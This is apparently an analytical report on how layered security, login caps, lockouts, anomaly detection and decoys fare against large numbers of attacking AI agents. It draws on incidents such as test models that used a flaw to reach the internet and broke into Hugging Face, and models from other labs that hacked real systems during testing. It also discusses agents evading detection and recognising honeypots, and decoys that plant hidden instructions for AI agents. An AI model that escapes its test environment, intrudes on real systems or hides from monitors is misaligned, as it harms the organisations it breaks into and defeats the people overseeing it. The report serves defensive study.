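Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Lohn, but two other models from 2026 give more pessimistic results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) builds on the fact that a network usually has many routes to the same data. If each route has three layers, and an attacker can bypass each layer 10% of the time, an attack along one route succeeds one time in a thousand. But an attacker who tries 100 such routes has a 9.5% chance of getting through at least one.

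This is Lohn's blocking formula with routes in place of attempts. The conclusions differ because Lohn adds layers, while the Alliance keeps three layers and adds routes. With six layers on each route, the same 100 routes would give a breach risk of 0.01%.

The Alliance is more persuasive in arguing that attackers can avoid the strongest layers, which Lohn's model obscures. In its example, a direct attack on a company's database has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. An attack through a developer's poorly protected computer has about a one-in-2,200 chance, because the password for the data is stored there. A thousand independent attempts at the second route would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, and extra layers around the database wouldn't change that. The Alliance makes clear that the probabilities are invented, but the stolen credentials at Hugging Face opened a similar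 shortcut.

Lohn's *n* should therefore be the number of layers on the easiest route, not the number of products a company has bought. Mell, Shook and Harang say in *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures* that a good layered defense is deep and narrow, with many layers and few independent routes. Routes that share a boundary can also help the defender. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that one control, such as requiring more than a password to log in, may close many routes at once.

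*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws instead of layers, and includes both kinds of sharing that Lohn leaves out. In this model, attackers who find a flaw attract more attackers, and one patch ends all use of the flaw. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if defenders find flaws, and can work through the queue of patches, faster than the number of attackers grows.

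In one example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders find flaws at 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20, and each flaw leads to 34 exploits on average. Doubling the power of AI on both sides raises attacker growth to 0.55 and patching to 1.20, but discovery to only 0.50. Attackers now grow faster than defenders find flaws, so the average number of exploits becomes infinite. Most flaws would still cause limited damage, but the few that go unnoticed for a long time would attract enough attackers to drive up the average.

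This result need not contradict Lohn's finding that equal speedups cancel out within an attack, because it depends on which rates double. Cosandal and colleagues keep fixed the rate at which each attacker uses a flaw and moves on, and the rate at which new flaws appear. If every rate in their model doubled, the average would stay at 34. If attackers moved on twice as fast but new flaws appeared no more often, it would fall to about 7. The example shows that doubling both sides' capabilities can leave the defender worse off, but not that it usually will.

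Their model fits internet-facing software better than Lohn's does, because an attacker may have to pass only one or two layers. They cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and run exploits for newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. The agents first ran code on a victim's system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 exposed installations in 48 countries. Unlike the Hugging Face intrusion, this campaign was deliberate. With so few layers to pass, an installation's safety depended mostly on whether it was patched before an agent reached it.

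## Whether rate limits and lockouts still work

In Lohn's models, attackers make as many attempts as their time and money allow. Rate limits and lockouts restrict that number, so large numbers of agents should weaken them less than most other defenses. This holds for guesses at a single account, but these defenses limit only the actions they count, and some of the most damaging attacks involve none of those actions.

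### What each cap counts

A service can count failed logins on each account, count requests from each source (such as a network address), or measure the total load on its systems.

| What the service counts | What the cap bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failed logins on one account | Guesses at that account's secret, whoever makes them | Guesses at all the other accounts |
| Requests from one source | What a single address or machine can do | How many sources an attacker has |
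| Total requests or failures | What all attackers do together | Which requests come from attackers and which from customers |

Adding agents does not give an attacker more guesses at an account that caps failed logins. If the cap is ten, 700 agents share those ten guesses.

A cap per source is weaker, because an operator's total is the cap multiplied by the number of sources. *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?* (Florêncio, Herley and Coskun) describes a cap that would allow each address about 25 failed logins a year. Making ten million guesses in a year would take 400,000 addresses, which is probably more than most criminals control, though the Emotet botnet infected four times as many machines.

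A cap on total requests limits all attackers together, but customers' requests count toward it too. A service that enforces the cap strictly will turn customers away during an attack, so a high total is more useful for triggering extra checks than for blocking requests.

### The rule for failed logins

In the US, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cap consecutive failed logins at 100 for each authenticator (whatever the user logs in with) on an account. The limit is a compromise between security and convenience, and agencies may set a lower one. Once the service disables an authenticator, the user has to register it with the account again.

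A code that a service sends to a phone expires within ten minutes, but sending a new one must not reset the count of failed guesses, or the cap would apply to each code instead of to the account. A successful login normally clears the count, so the rule limits guesses between successful logins, not over the account's lifetime. Florêncio and colleagues suggest also watching the ratio of failed to successful logins, which rises if somebody keeps guessing.

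NIST requires a cap on failed login attempts for all passwords, but requires one for one-time codes only if they are shorter than 64 bits. A 64-bit code has about 18 quintillion possible values, and trying them all at 100 guesses a second would take nearly six billion years.

Login caps don't rely on the attacker being slow, since simple guessing programs could always outpace a person at a keyboard. According to Florêncio and colleagues, US Defense Department guidelines suggested limiting password attempts to between one per second and one per minute as far back as 1985.

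### One account and a million accounts

Suppose a service protects each account with a random six-digit code and allows ten guesses per account. The chance of breaking into a given account is ten in a million, whether one agent makes all ten guesses or ten agents make one each.

If the service has a million accounts, the cap allows ten million guesses in total. Each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so an attacker who uses them all would breach ten accounts on average and is almost certain to breach at least one.

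Tightening the cap on guesses can't fix this. Even a cap of one guess per account would leave one expected breach, and it would lock out anyone who mistyped a code. Lengthening the code works much better. With eight digits and ten guesses per account, the expected number of breaches falls from ten to 0.1.

Florêncio and colleagues made the same point in 2007 about an imaginary bank with ten million customers and six-digit PINs. The bank locks an account for a day after three failures, so someone who attacks one account for ten years can try only about 1% of the possible PINs. But ten million guesses spread over all the customers should open ten accounts, and each account records only about one failure, which looks like a typing mistake. A bank with only five customers could rely on the lockout alone, because ten years of constant guessing would give at most a 5% chance of opening any account.

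A large service therefore also has to monitor the total number of guesses. If the bank noticed the attack and stopped it after 100,000 guesses, the expected number of breaches would be 0.1 instead of 10. How soon it would notice depends on how many honest mistakes its customers make.

Usernames can help too. If the bank used nine-digit Social Security numbers as usernames, only about 1% of the possible numbers would belong to customers, so an attacker without a customer list would need about 100 million guesses per breach. Florêncio and colleagues would rather lengthen usernames than passwords because people can safely write a username down.

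### Passwords that people choose

People choose passwords that are far easier to guess than random codes. *Science of Guessing* estimates that passwords provide fewer than 10 bits of security against someone guessing online across many accounts, which is no better than a random choice from about a thousand options. With the same limit of ten guesses per account, an attacker would then open about 1% of accounts, or 10,000 out of a million, compared with ten for the random code.

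The usual remedy is a blocklist of passwords that users may not choose. NIST requires one and says it should be long enough to include the passwords an attacker would probably guess before reaching the limit on failed attempts. It sees little benefit in a much longer list.

*An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) estimates that one account should expect at most about a million guesses from an online attack. *Pushing on String*, a follow-up by the same researchers, argues that services have little reason to allow nearly that many, because someone who has forgotten a password is unlikely to try more than a dozen or so. They estimate that blocking a million common passwords might leave the rest able to withstand about 100,000 guesses, a thousand times as many as a cap of 100 would allow.

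Without a limit on attempts, a login system that checks 100 passwords a second would let an attacker try a million in under three hours. A simple program can guess that fast, so hundreds of AI agents add very little to plain guessing.

AI agents might still make each guess better. Florêncio and colleagues point out that "Sn00py2" is a stronger password than "749278" by the usual measures, but may be much easier to guess for someone who knows its owner. Agents could research a million people, which no criminal group could do, and a cap on the number of guesses doesn't limit the quality of each guess. This is speculative, and the research wouldn't help attackers guess random codes or passwords generated by a password manager.

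### What strict lockouts cost users

A lower cap reduces breaches but also locks out more people who mistype or misremember their passwords. In the six-digit example, going from ten guesses to three would reduce the expected breaches from ten to three. Adding two digits would reduce them much further, so lowering the cap is a poor choice for most services.

Attackers can also fail logins on purpose to lock real users out. MITRE's *Inducing Account Lockout*, an entry in a public catalog of attack patterns, rates the likelihood of this as high. Florêncio and colleagues considered an investment company with about 30 million online customers and a rule that locks an account for 24 hours after three failures. An attacker with the full customer list could lock every account using 90 million failed logins, or about 1,000 a second for a day.

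*Account Lockouts* checked 2,066 organizations for this weakness, focusing on Microsoft services, and found that between 58% and 77% had vulnerable login pages. An attack could succeed completely with 13 kilobytes of traffic a second, which almost any internet connection can supply. The attack doesn't require parallel agents, and strict lockouts were a liability long before such agents existed.

That is why most automatic lockouts expire by themselves, as CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts* explains in its copy of another NIST standard. An expiring lockout limits guesses per day, while disabling the password limits the total. Expiring lockouts therefore help an attacker who can wait, as agents can. But by the bank's figures, ten years of guessing gives an attacker a 1% chance of getting into one account, which seems an acceptable risk to avoid locking customers out indefinitely.

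### Alternatives to locking the account

Growing delays inconvenience honest users less than lockouts do. NIST suggests waits that rise from 30 seconds to an hour as an account nears its limit on failed attempts. Florêncio and colleagues describe a wait that starts at one second and doubles with each failure. Someone who mistypes twice barely notices it, but the wait is 12 days after 20 failures and more than a year after 25. Because the wait applies to the account, a thousand agents trying to get into it must wait as long as one would.

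The account's real owner would also have to wait, so one proposal is to count failed logins separately for addresses from which the owner has logged in before. Failures from other addresses then don't affect an owner logging in from home, while wrong guesses from the home address still count.

Services can also require an extra check before a login. NIST lists bot-detection challenges and signals such as location, timing and browser details. The best-known challenge is the CAPTCHA, which relies on tasks that are easier for people than for machines. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) discusses CAPTCHAs alongside puzzles that make every request use some computing. Puzzles seem like the safer long-term choice, because even an agent that can solve them must use computing to do so.

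Suppose a puzzle adds one cent to the cost of each guess. A guess at a random six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so the puzzle adds $10,000 to the expected cost of breaching the account. A guess at a typical password has a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the puzzle adds only $10. Puzzles therefore complement strong secrets but can't replace them.

The most thorough solution is cryptographic authentication, which leaves attackers nothing to guess. The service sends a random challenge, and the user's device returns a signature that only its secret key can produce. NIST requires at least 112 bits of strength for the keys in logins designed to resist phishing, so making more attempts hardly helps an attacker. An impostor website also can't reuse anything it receives from such a login.

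However, accounts usually need a way back in for people who lose their device. NIST allows saved recovery codes as short as six digits. An attacker could try to guess a code that short even if the account's key is unguessable, so the cap on guesses still matters.

### Attacks that caps don't count

A stolen password that works the first time adds nothing to the count of failed logins that triggers a lockout. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, used working credentials they had found exposed online.

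Credentials like these are plentiful. Two outlets reported different login figures from Cloudflare (2026), whose network protects about 20% of the web. heise's *Cyber Attacks in 2026* reports that 63% of all logins used compromised credentials, while Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* gives 46% for login attempts by people. Both figures can be right, since bots probably use leaked passwords more often than people do. Many of the people in the 46% are presumably account owners still using a leaked password, and an attacker with the same password needs only one attempt.

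Services can check new passwords against leaked ones, and NIST requires them to force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. A second factor also stops most attackers who have only a password. But malware on a user's computer can steal session tokens, which prove that the user has already logged in, so a thief with a valid token doesn't have to log in.

Caps on login attempts are also useless if attackers can guess on their own machines. Services normally store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, and someone who steals the file of hashes can test guesses against it without contacting the service. *Pushing on String* estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could make about 100 trillion guesses at each of a million accounts in four months. That is 100 million times as many guesses per account as in the worst online attack it expects. In a study it cites, that many guesses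 would have cracked 48% of passwords at Carnegie Mellon University, despite rules on length and character types.

Defenders can make each guess slower by repeating the scrambling. With 10,000 repetitions, an attacker who could have made 100 trillion guesses can make only ten billion in the same time, which is still far more than most passwords can withstand. A better method mixes in a secret key that never leaves a separate hardware module. The stolen file is then useless on its own, because every guess has to go through the defender's module. NIST recommends a keyed step like this.

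Rate limits on a victim's server also can't slow a search for software flaws that happens elsewhere. An attacker with a copy of a program can have agents study it on private machines for as long as the money lasts, and the victim may see only the final, successful attempt. Unlike password guessing, finding flaws takes judgment and varied approaches, so adding agents can make a real difference.

### Slowing risky actions on purpose

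Some limits still help after an attacker has logged in. Human approvals and throttled transfers, which Lohn counts among the defender's advantages, impose waits that faster agents don't shorten.

Lohn's delay model shows how much holding a risky action can help. If defenders take an hour on average to notice an intruder, with the same chance of noticing in every minute, a four-hour hold would let about 18 of 1,000 independent attempts through unnoticed. An eight-hour hold would let through about one in 3,000. These are new calculations using his formula, and they assume that someone is watching the whole time. If nobody is watching overnight, the hold mostly delays the company's own staff.

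How well throttling works also depends on whether the company limits each account or the whole file store. Suppose an intruder wants 500 gigabytes of files, and each account may copy ten gigabytes a day. The theft would take 50 days with one stolen account, but only one day with 50. If the company also limited copying from the whole store to 50 gigabytes a day, the theft would take at least ten days however many accounts the intruder had. That limit would restrict employees too, and it wouldn't protect something as small as a signing key.

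Human approval can fail when people receive too many requests. Login systems used to send requests to a user's phone and ask the user to compare two codes and approve. NIST no longer accepts this method, because attackers sent so many requests that some users approved one just to stop them. It now requires the user to copy a code from one device to the other, and recommends a limit on how many notifications a service sends. Companies that rely on human approval for risky actions should probably do the same, because hundreds of agents could send so many requests that even a careful reviewer starts approving them without checking.

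### Measurements of agents against caps

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well login caps work against attacking AI agents. The available figures mostly count bots or attacks of every kind. Bots made 94% of the login attempts that Cloudflare observed, but a bot can be a simple script. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* reports that attacks on logins and identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and that more than 97% of them relied on guessing passwords in bulk. Those figures don't separate out AI agents either, but they suggest that attackers still find enough weak passwords and unprotected accounts to make guessing worthwhile.

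The closest measurement of how rate limits affect AI traffic covers crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* describes throttling individual addresses and then whole blocks of neighboring addresses that behave mechanically. It estimates that this can often reduce a small organization's traffic by 90 to 95%. This shows that per-source limits can control heavy automated traffic from recognizable data centers, but it is weak evidence that they would stop intruders, who may need very few requests.

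Legitimate agents will complicate request limits further. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites stop blocking agents by default and limit their rate instead. Anonymous agents would get the same free access as anonymous people, and agents that log in would get whatever their user has paid for. Websites would probably have to raise some limits they set for people clicking through pages. Caps on failed logins should need much less adjustment, because an agent with its user's correct password is unlikely to fail repeatedly.

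## Whether volume gives attackers away

A stolen password that works the first time doesn't trigger a lockout, but what the intruder does next may still look unusual. Anomaly detection therefore covers much of what caps on logins miss. Large numbers of agents leave more traces to detect, but they also give analysts more to read. Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune, lists "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that agents increase.

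Suppose each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of setting off an alert. An agent that takes 25 actions, roughly the average at Hugging Face, has a 0.25% chance of setting off an alert. Four hundred such agents take 10,000 actions, and the chance of at least one alert rises to 63%. If analysts leave 67% of alerts unread, as in the study Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, the chance that anyone reads at least one of these alerts is about 28%.

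### The base-rate problem

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. For example, a detector might flag 99% of malicious events and only 1% of harmless ones. If one event in 10,000 is malicious, about 99 of every 100 alarms are still false, because harmless events vastly outnumber malicious ones.

The best figures on real alerts come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research center in Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million alerts that the center's network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and at least 49% had a harmless explanation, such as an old system that the center had decided to tolerate.

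Software handled 45% of the alerts automatically, leaving about 13,000 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had done nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had 20 seconds for each alert.

Suppose a company gets 100,000 alerts in a day, ten of them real, and parallel agents then set off 1,000 more real ones. The share of real alerts rises from 0.01% to 1%. If an analyst opens 500 alerts at random, the chance that at least one is real rises from about 5% to more than 99%.

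But the analyst also has to recognize the alert as real, and many of the new alerts will record failed probes like those that arrive all day. Suppose analysts correctly identify 90% of real alerts and mistake 5% of harmless ones for attacks. If only 1% of alerts are real, about 85% of the alerts they escalate will be false.

Analysts may judge alerts slightly more accurately as real alerts become more common. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people trained on sets where 52% of alerts were real later caught more attacks, and raised fewer false alarms, than people trained on sets where 12% were real. Both shares are far higher than those in security centers, so the effect may not carry over to a rise from 0.01% to 1%.

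The volume helps defenders much more if software groups the 1,000 alerts into a single case. The analyst then judges one intrusion, supported by 1,000 pieces of evidence, instead of 1,000 events that each look trivial.

### Joining related alerts

Software can only join alerts that have something in common, such as a machine, an account or a network address. Suppose the company's 100,000 ordinary alerts are spread evenly over 5,000 machines, or 20 each. If the agents' 1,000 alerts all concern ten machines, each of those has 120 and stands out. If the agents spread their activity evenly over all the machines, one in five has 21 alerts instead of 20, and nobody will notice.

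Real alerts are much less evenly spread. At the Illinois center, 2.3% of the targeted machines accounted for 55% of the alerts, so a hundred extra alerts could easily go unnoticed on a busy server. Grouping alerts by network address can also fail. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion in May 2026 that the security company Sysdig judged to be led by an AI agent. The intrusion took less than an hour and came through 11 addresses.

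The center's records include 11 successful attacks from the period, and one of them produced about 95% of the alerts that Yang and colleagues could link to a successful attack. In that attack, the intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off 1,101 of the day's 17,839 alerts. The network alerts were no help in four other attacks. Three of those intruders had done little that a network monitor could detect, such as stealing a few credentials or sending a few phishing emails, and users or other staff noticed them instead.

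Those attacks predate capable agents, but they suggest that volume helps defenders detect intruders who scan and guess, and is much less helpful for detecting one who already has a working password and knows what to take.

There is good evidence that combining weak alerts can help detect attacks. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested a model that does this at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it found all 592 attacks with two false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that rare combinations of alerts on one machine identified all three of the attacks they could check. This fits the finding by Uetz and colleagues that rarity helps to rank alerts.

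But many companies' tools don't do this well. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reviews research showing that commercial products for protecting individual computers tend to split a multi-step attack into separate alerts. One analysis it cites, of 37 vendors, concluded that an alert about a single step doesn't provide enough confidence for a product to act.

In Prinos and Brush's own experiment, alerts did add up. They repeatedly ran an automated attack tool against a lab of eight computers protected by Microsoft Defender. Alerts left over from earlier runs raised the computers' risk scores until Defender cut off later attacks almost as soon as they started. Several runs in a row produced next to no data, so the researchers had to clear the old alerts before each new run.

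In this case volume gave the attacker away. But the lab had no employees generating harmless alerts, so nearly every alert came from an attack. A company that let alerts accumulate in the same way might cut off its own staff.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's software for linking alerts worked. Several monitoring tools produced signals that were each ambiguous on their own, and AI software linked them into "a coherent attack signal", according to the company's July 27 timeline, as quoted by the security company Anzenna. Hugging Face also said in its first account, from July 16, that correlating the signals flagged the compromise. noze reports that correlation was missing, which conflicts with both of the company's accounts.

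The failure came afterward, when the system didn't raise the alert's severity. It therefore never paged the engineer on call, and Hugging Face lost response time. Anzenna notes that Hugging Face hasn't said when the signal appeared. The agents first read files on the company's servers early on a Saturday and lost access on Monday, so the delay could have been anything from minutes to more than two days.

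Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Good detection is of little use if nobody receives the alert. The change is inexpensive and would have helped just as much against a human intruder.

The volume of the agents' actions gave the software many signals to link, but Hugging Face also says that the successful route was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". Hugging Face's own tools could have noticed at most about 12,700 of the roughly 17,600 actions, because, as Anzenna points out, 4,914 took place on other organizations' machines before the agents had touched Hugging Face.

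Reading the evidence afterward was also a problem. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the attackers' logs, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked many requests. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

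According to noze, a first simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords, keys and other secrets in them, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding.

### AISI's test on its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which the institute's staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its cloud research platform. The copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see.

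A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one, which scans the cloud environment and runs a sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

The models found several serious flaws. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

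Lohn's models use a single number for the chance of detecting each failed attempt, and his results depend heavily on it. In AISI's test, that number was zero with one product and somewhat higher with another, though the agents and platform were the same. How visible agents are evidently depends a good deal on which product the defender uses.

The better product caught repetition, which fits the idea that volume exposes attackers. But AISI doesn't say whether the five successful steps set off any of the alerts, or how many harmless alerts an analyst would also have had to read. Nobody had to respond to the alerts, so the test also doesn't show whether a security team would have stopped the agents in time.

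### Forecasts and observations

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacking agents to stay below alert thresholds and to resemble the legitimate agents that companies run. They hedge nearly all of these forecasts with "may" or "could", and conclude that a "significant detection gap" between conventional and agent-run attacks appears likely. Their evidence comes mostly from malware that rewrites itself and from human intruders who use a company's own tools.

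The agents observed so far have been fairly conspicuous. Elastic, a company that sells detection software, lists telltale signs reported by Hugging Face's investigators. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart, and followed skilled moves with malformed commands. They also left encryption keys behind, and their searches included terms from the benchmark they were trying to beat.

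Some of these signs may come from working in parallel, since an agent that doesn't know what the others have done will repeat it. Better coordination would remove those signs. Nobody had asked these agents to be discreet, but a criminal could. Irregular's tests suggest that discretion is harder than it sounds, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion only about half the time.

An intruder who stays below a detection threshold by doing little gives up much of the advantage of having many agents. Agents can avoid this by spreading the work over many accounts and machines, but they have to take those over first, and each takeover is another chance to be noticed.

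Varying its tools and routes doesn't hide an agent completely either, because it usually still has to collect credentials, use them somewhere unusual, and send data out. Elastic recommends watching for those outcomes instead of particular commands. This is sensible, but Elastic sells such rules, and it tested them on the Hugging Face intrusion only by replaying it from public information with invented data.

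The second half of the forecast, that malicious agents will resemble legitimate ones, has better support, though the evidence concerns ordinary software. The Illinois center's own security scans set off nearly 195,000 alerts, and testers it had hired set off another 2.7 million. Yang and colleagues also found 384 internal addresses scanning other machines for no documented reason. At least some were legitimate scanners and web crawlers that other departments or members of the security team had set up without documenting them.

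A security team that can't keep track of its colleagues' scanners will probably struggle to keep track of their AI agents, which do a much wider range of things. But nobody seems to have measured how often analysts confuse malicious agents with legitimate ones.

### Decoys

Decoy systems, or honeypots, can avoid the base-rate problem. Employees have no reason to use a decoy inside a company's network, so almost any contact with it is suspicious.

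A large group of agents is more likely than a single intruder to touch a decoy. Suppose one of a network's 100 machines is a decoy. An intruder who tries five machines at random has a 5% chance of hitting it. If 60 agents each do the same, the chance that at least one hits it is about 95%. Agents that share notes would repeat fewer searches and could warn one another once they recognized the decoy.

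Decoys on the open internet attract many visitors besides AI agents. *OllamaDrama* (2026) set up four imitations of servers that run AI models and left them online for 84 days, from June to September 2026. The decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 interactions a day for each decoy. The count includes every kind of visitor, so it doesn't show how many were agents.

Researchers first tried to identify agents by planting hidden instructions in decoys. An AI model would follow these instructions, while a simple script would ignore them. This is becoming less reliable as developers train models to reject such instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) instead uses decoys that require the agent to write something before it can proceed. A decoy might, for example, require a written record of a change before providing fake credentials. Models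 differ in wording, organization and the details they include, so the text helps to identify the model.

The method identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Other tests examine the behavior of the agent's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. These tests identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. Some of the decoys include a prompt for the model's name, and when the researchers told agents to give a false one, the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

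Pasquini and colleagues tested known models in their own experiments. An attacker might use a model they didn't test, and a defender who identifies the model still doesn't know who is running it.

Agents can also learn to recognize decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a security-testing agent that identified common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, compared with 19% without them.

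A decoy may be worth having even if an agent eventually recognizes it. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) proposes also judging decoys by how much the attacker spends on AI before reaching a confident decision. *Honeyval* (2026) tested decoys whose replies came from a language model. These decoys kept most attacking agents busy for longer than a decoy with fixed rules did, and they usually cost less to run than the attack.

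That cost advantage may disappear when there are many requests. An agent can write a short script that sends many requests, but the decoy in *Honeyval* has to call its model separately to answer each one.

### What AI companies can see

A company that hosts the attacker's model can see much more of an attack than any victim can. It can read the model's instructions, its reasoning and the commands it issues against every target, while each victim sees only what reaches its own systems. Anthropic had this access in the GTG-1002 case, and Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's records to study the reasoning of the agents at Hugging Face.

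AI companies also have a base-rate problem, because security professionals send many requests that look like an attacker's. For example, safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators because their requests resembled an attacker's.

A company may also see an attack and fail to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May, an OpenAI team saw test models using a flaw to get onto the internet. That was about six weeks before the attack began, and the tests continued even after the June 27 alert. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Both OpenAI and Hugging Face had a useful warning and didn't treat it as urgent.

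Victims may not have noticed other cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

An AI company sees much less of an attack when the attackers divide the work among different companies' models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign that used an open-weight model from DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder steps, so Anthropic could have seen only part of it. They also cite an experiment in which two models together produced malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% for either model alone. The experiment used models that are now old and measured how well safeguards prevent misuse, not whether anyone noticed it. But it does show that requests that look harmless separately can add up to something harmful.

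Spreading an attack over several companies also gives each company a chance to notice something. Only attackers who run open-weight models on private hardware avoid that risk.

### Identifiers and shared alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that each legitimate agent carry a persistent identifier that others could verify cryptographically, along with details such as its operator, its underlying model and what it is allowed to do. A trusted registry would issue, confirm and revoke the identifiers. The team wants to start with critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, because regulators already have some influence there.

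This would reduce the number of harmless alerts, but probably not by enough on its own. In the earlier example, ten of 100,000 alerts were real. If identifiers let analysts set aside half of the harmless ones, the share of real alerts would rise only from 0.01% to 0.02%. Setting aside 90% would raise it to 0.1%. Setting alerts aside is also risky, because an attacker might take over an agent with a valid identifier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that defenders would have to combine identifiers with monitoring of what agents do.

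The team also proposes a standard format for AI companies to report malicious agents, and the reports could feed into its Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. With such a system, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents it was dealing with, but only if OpenAI had considered its own early warnings worth reporting. OpenAI did not make the connection until July 20.

Pooling alerts doesn't solve the base-rate problem by itself. Suppose agents set off 1,000 alerts in one day, spread evenly across 30 companies that each also get 100,000 ordinary alerts. Each company sees about 33 alerts from the agents, or 0.03% of its total. If the companies pool their alerts, 1,000 out of about three million come from the agents, which is still 0.03%.

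The companies need a feature that links the real alerts across organizations and is rare elsewhere. The address of a server the attacker controls would work well while the attacker keeps using it. The name of the attacker's model would be much less useful, because many unrelated attackers and legitimate users are likely to run the same few popular models.

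## Stopping an intrusion in time

Once a security team knows that an alert is real, it has to cut the intruder off before the damage becomes serious. Companies often judge how long they have by breakout time, the time an intruder takes to reach a second machine or gain higher privileges. Criminals' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that introduced the measure. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

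CrowdStrike's averages cover only the intrusions it observed, and the company sells detection and response, so it benefits when customers worry about speed. The averages are still useful as a rough deadline for stopping an intrusion.

### Why breakout times fell

CrowdStrike links the drop in breakout time to AI. MalwareTech objects that the company's graph shows breakout times falling since 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives earlier averages of 1 hour 58 minutes from CrowdStrike's 2018 report and 48 minutes from its 2025 report. The average therefore fell about 12% a year between those reports, then 40% in the latest year. AI could have contributed to the steeper drop, but one year's average from one company is weak evidence, and the 2018 figure may cover a different mix of attackers.

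CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, weakened the case in September when he said he had been wrong to describe the 27-second breakout as machine speed. He said it was "human speed with better tools".

Criminals have also become faster by organizing their work differently. Some groups specialize in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group. Columbus cites the security company Mandiant, which found that the median handoff took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks this is partly because the first group now installs the tools the second will need. A minor infection that a security team once had most of a working day to deal with may now be the start of a serious attack.

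Some agents used in real attacks do move faster than people, though. CrowdStrike traced four campaigns between May and August 2026 in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code. One attacker compromised at least 15 healthcare organizations in Argentina. In one organization's network, an agent tried a new route 29 seconds after the defenses blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes from the server that manages the network's accounts.

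Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents together averaged only about 160 recovered actions an hour, so the rate probably depends a good deal on the task and on what counts as a command.

Security companies disagree about how common such attacks are. Rapid7 reports that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks. Microsoft has warned that AI cuts the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions by agents from July to late October 2026 as in the first half of the year, though the total may still be small.

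### From alert to containment

MalwareTech points out that with an average breakout of 29 minutes, the whole organization has that long to get from the first alert to containment. Analysts get only part of that time to judge the alert. Suppose the alert appears after one minute, an analyst takes 20 minutes to triage it, a manager takes ten to approve a response, and the IT department takes 30 to carry it out. The table shows how the total changes as software takes over more of the work.

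| Steps that software takes over | Alert | Triage | Decision | Containment | Total | Chance of acting before breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after the alert | 1 min | 20 min | 10 min | 30 min | 61 min | 12% |
| Triage | 1 min | 1 min | 10 min | 30 min | 42 min | 23% |
| Triage and decision | 1 min | 1 min | 0 min | 30 min | 32 min | 33% |
| Triage, decision and containment | 1 min | 1 min | 0 min | 1 min | 3 min | 90% |

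The times are invented. The last column assumes that the intruder is equally likely to break out in any given minute and takes 29 minutes on average.

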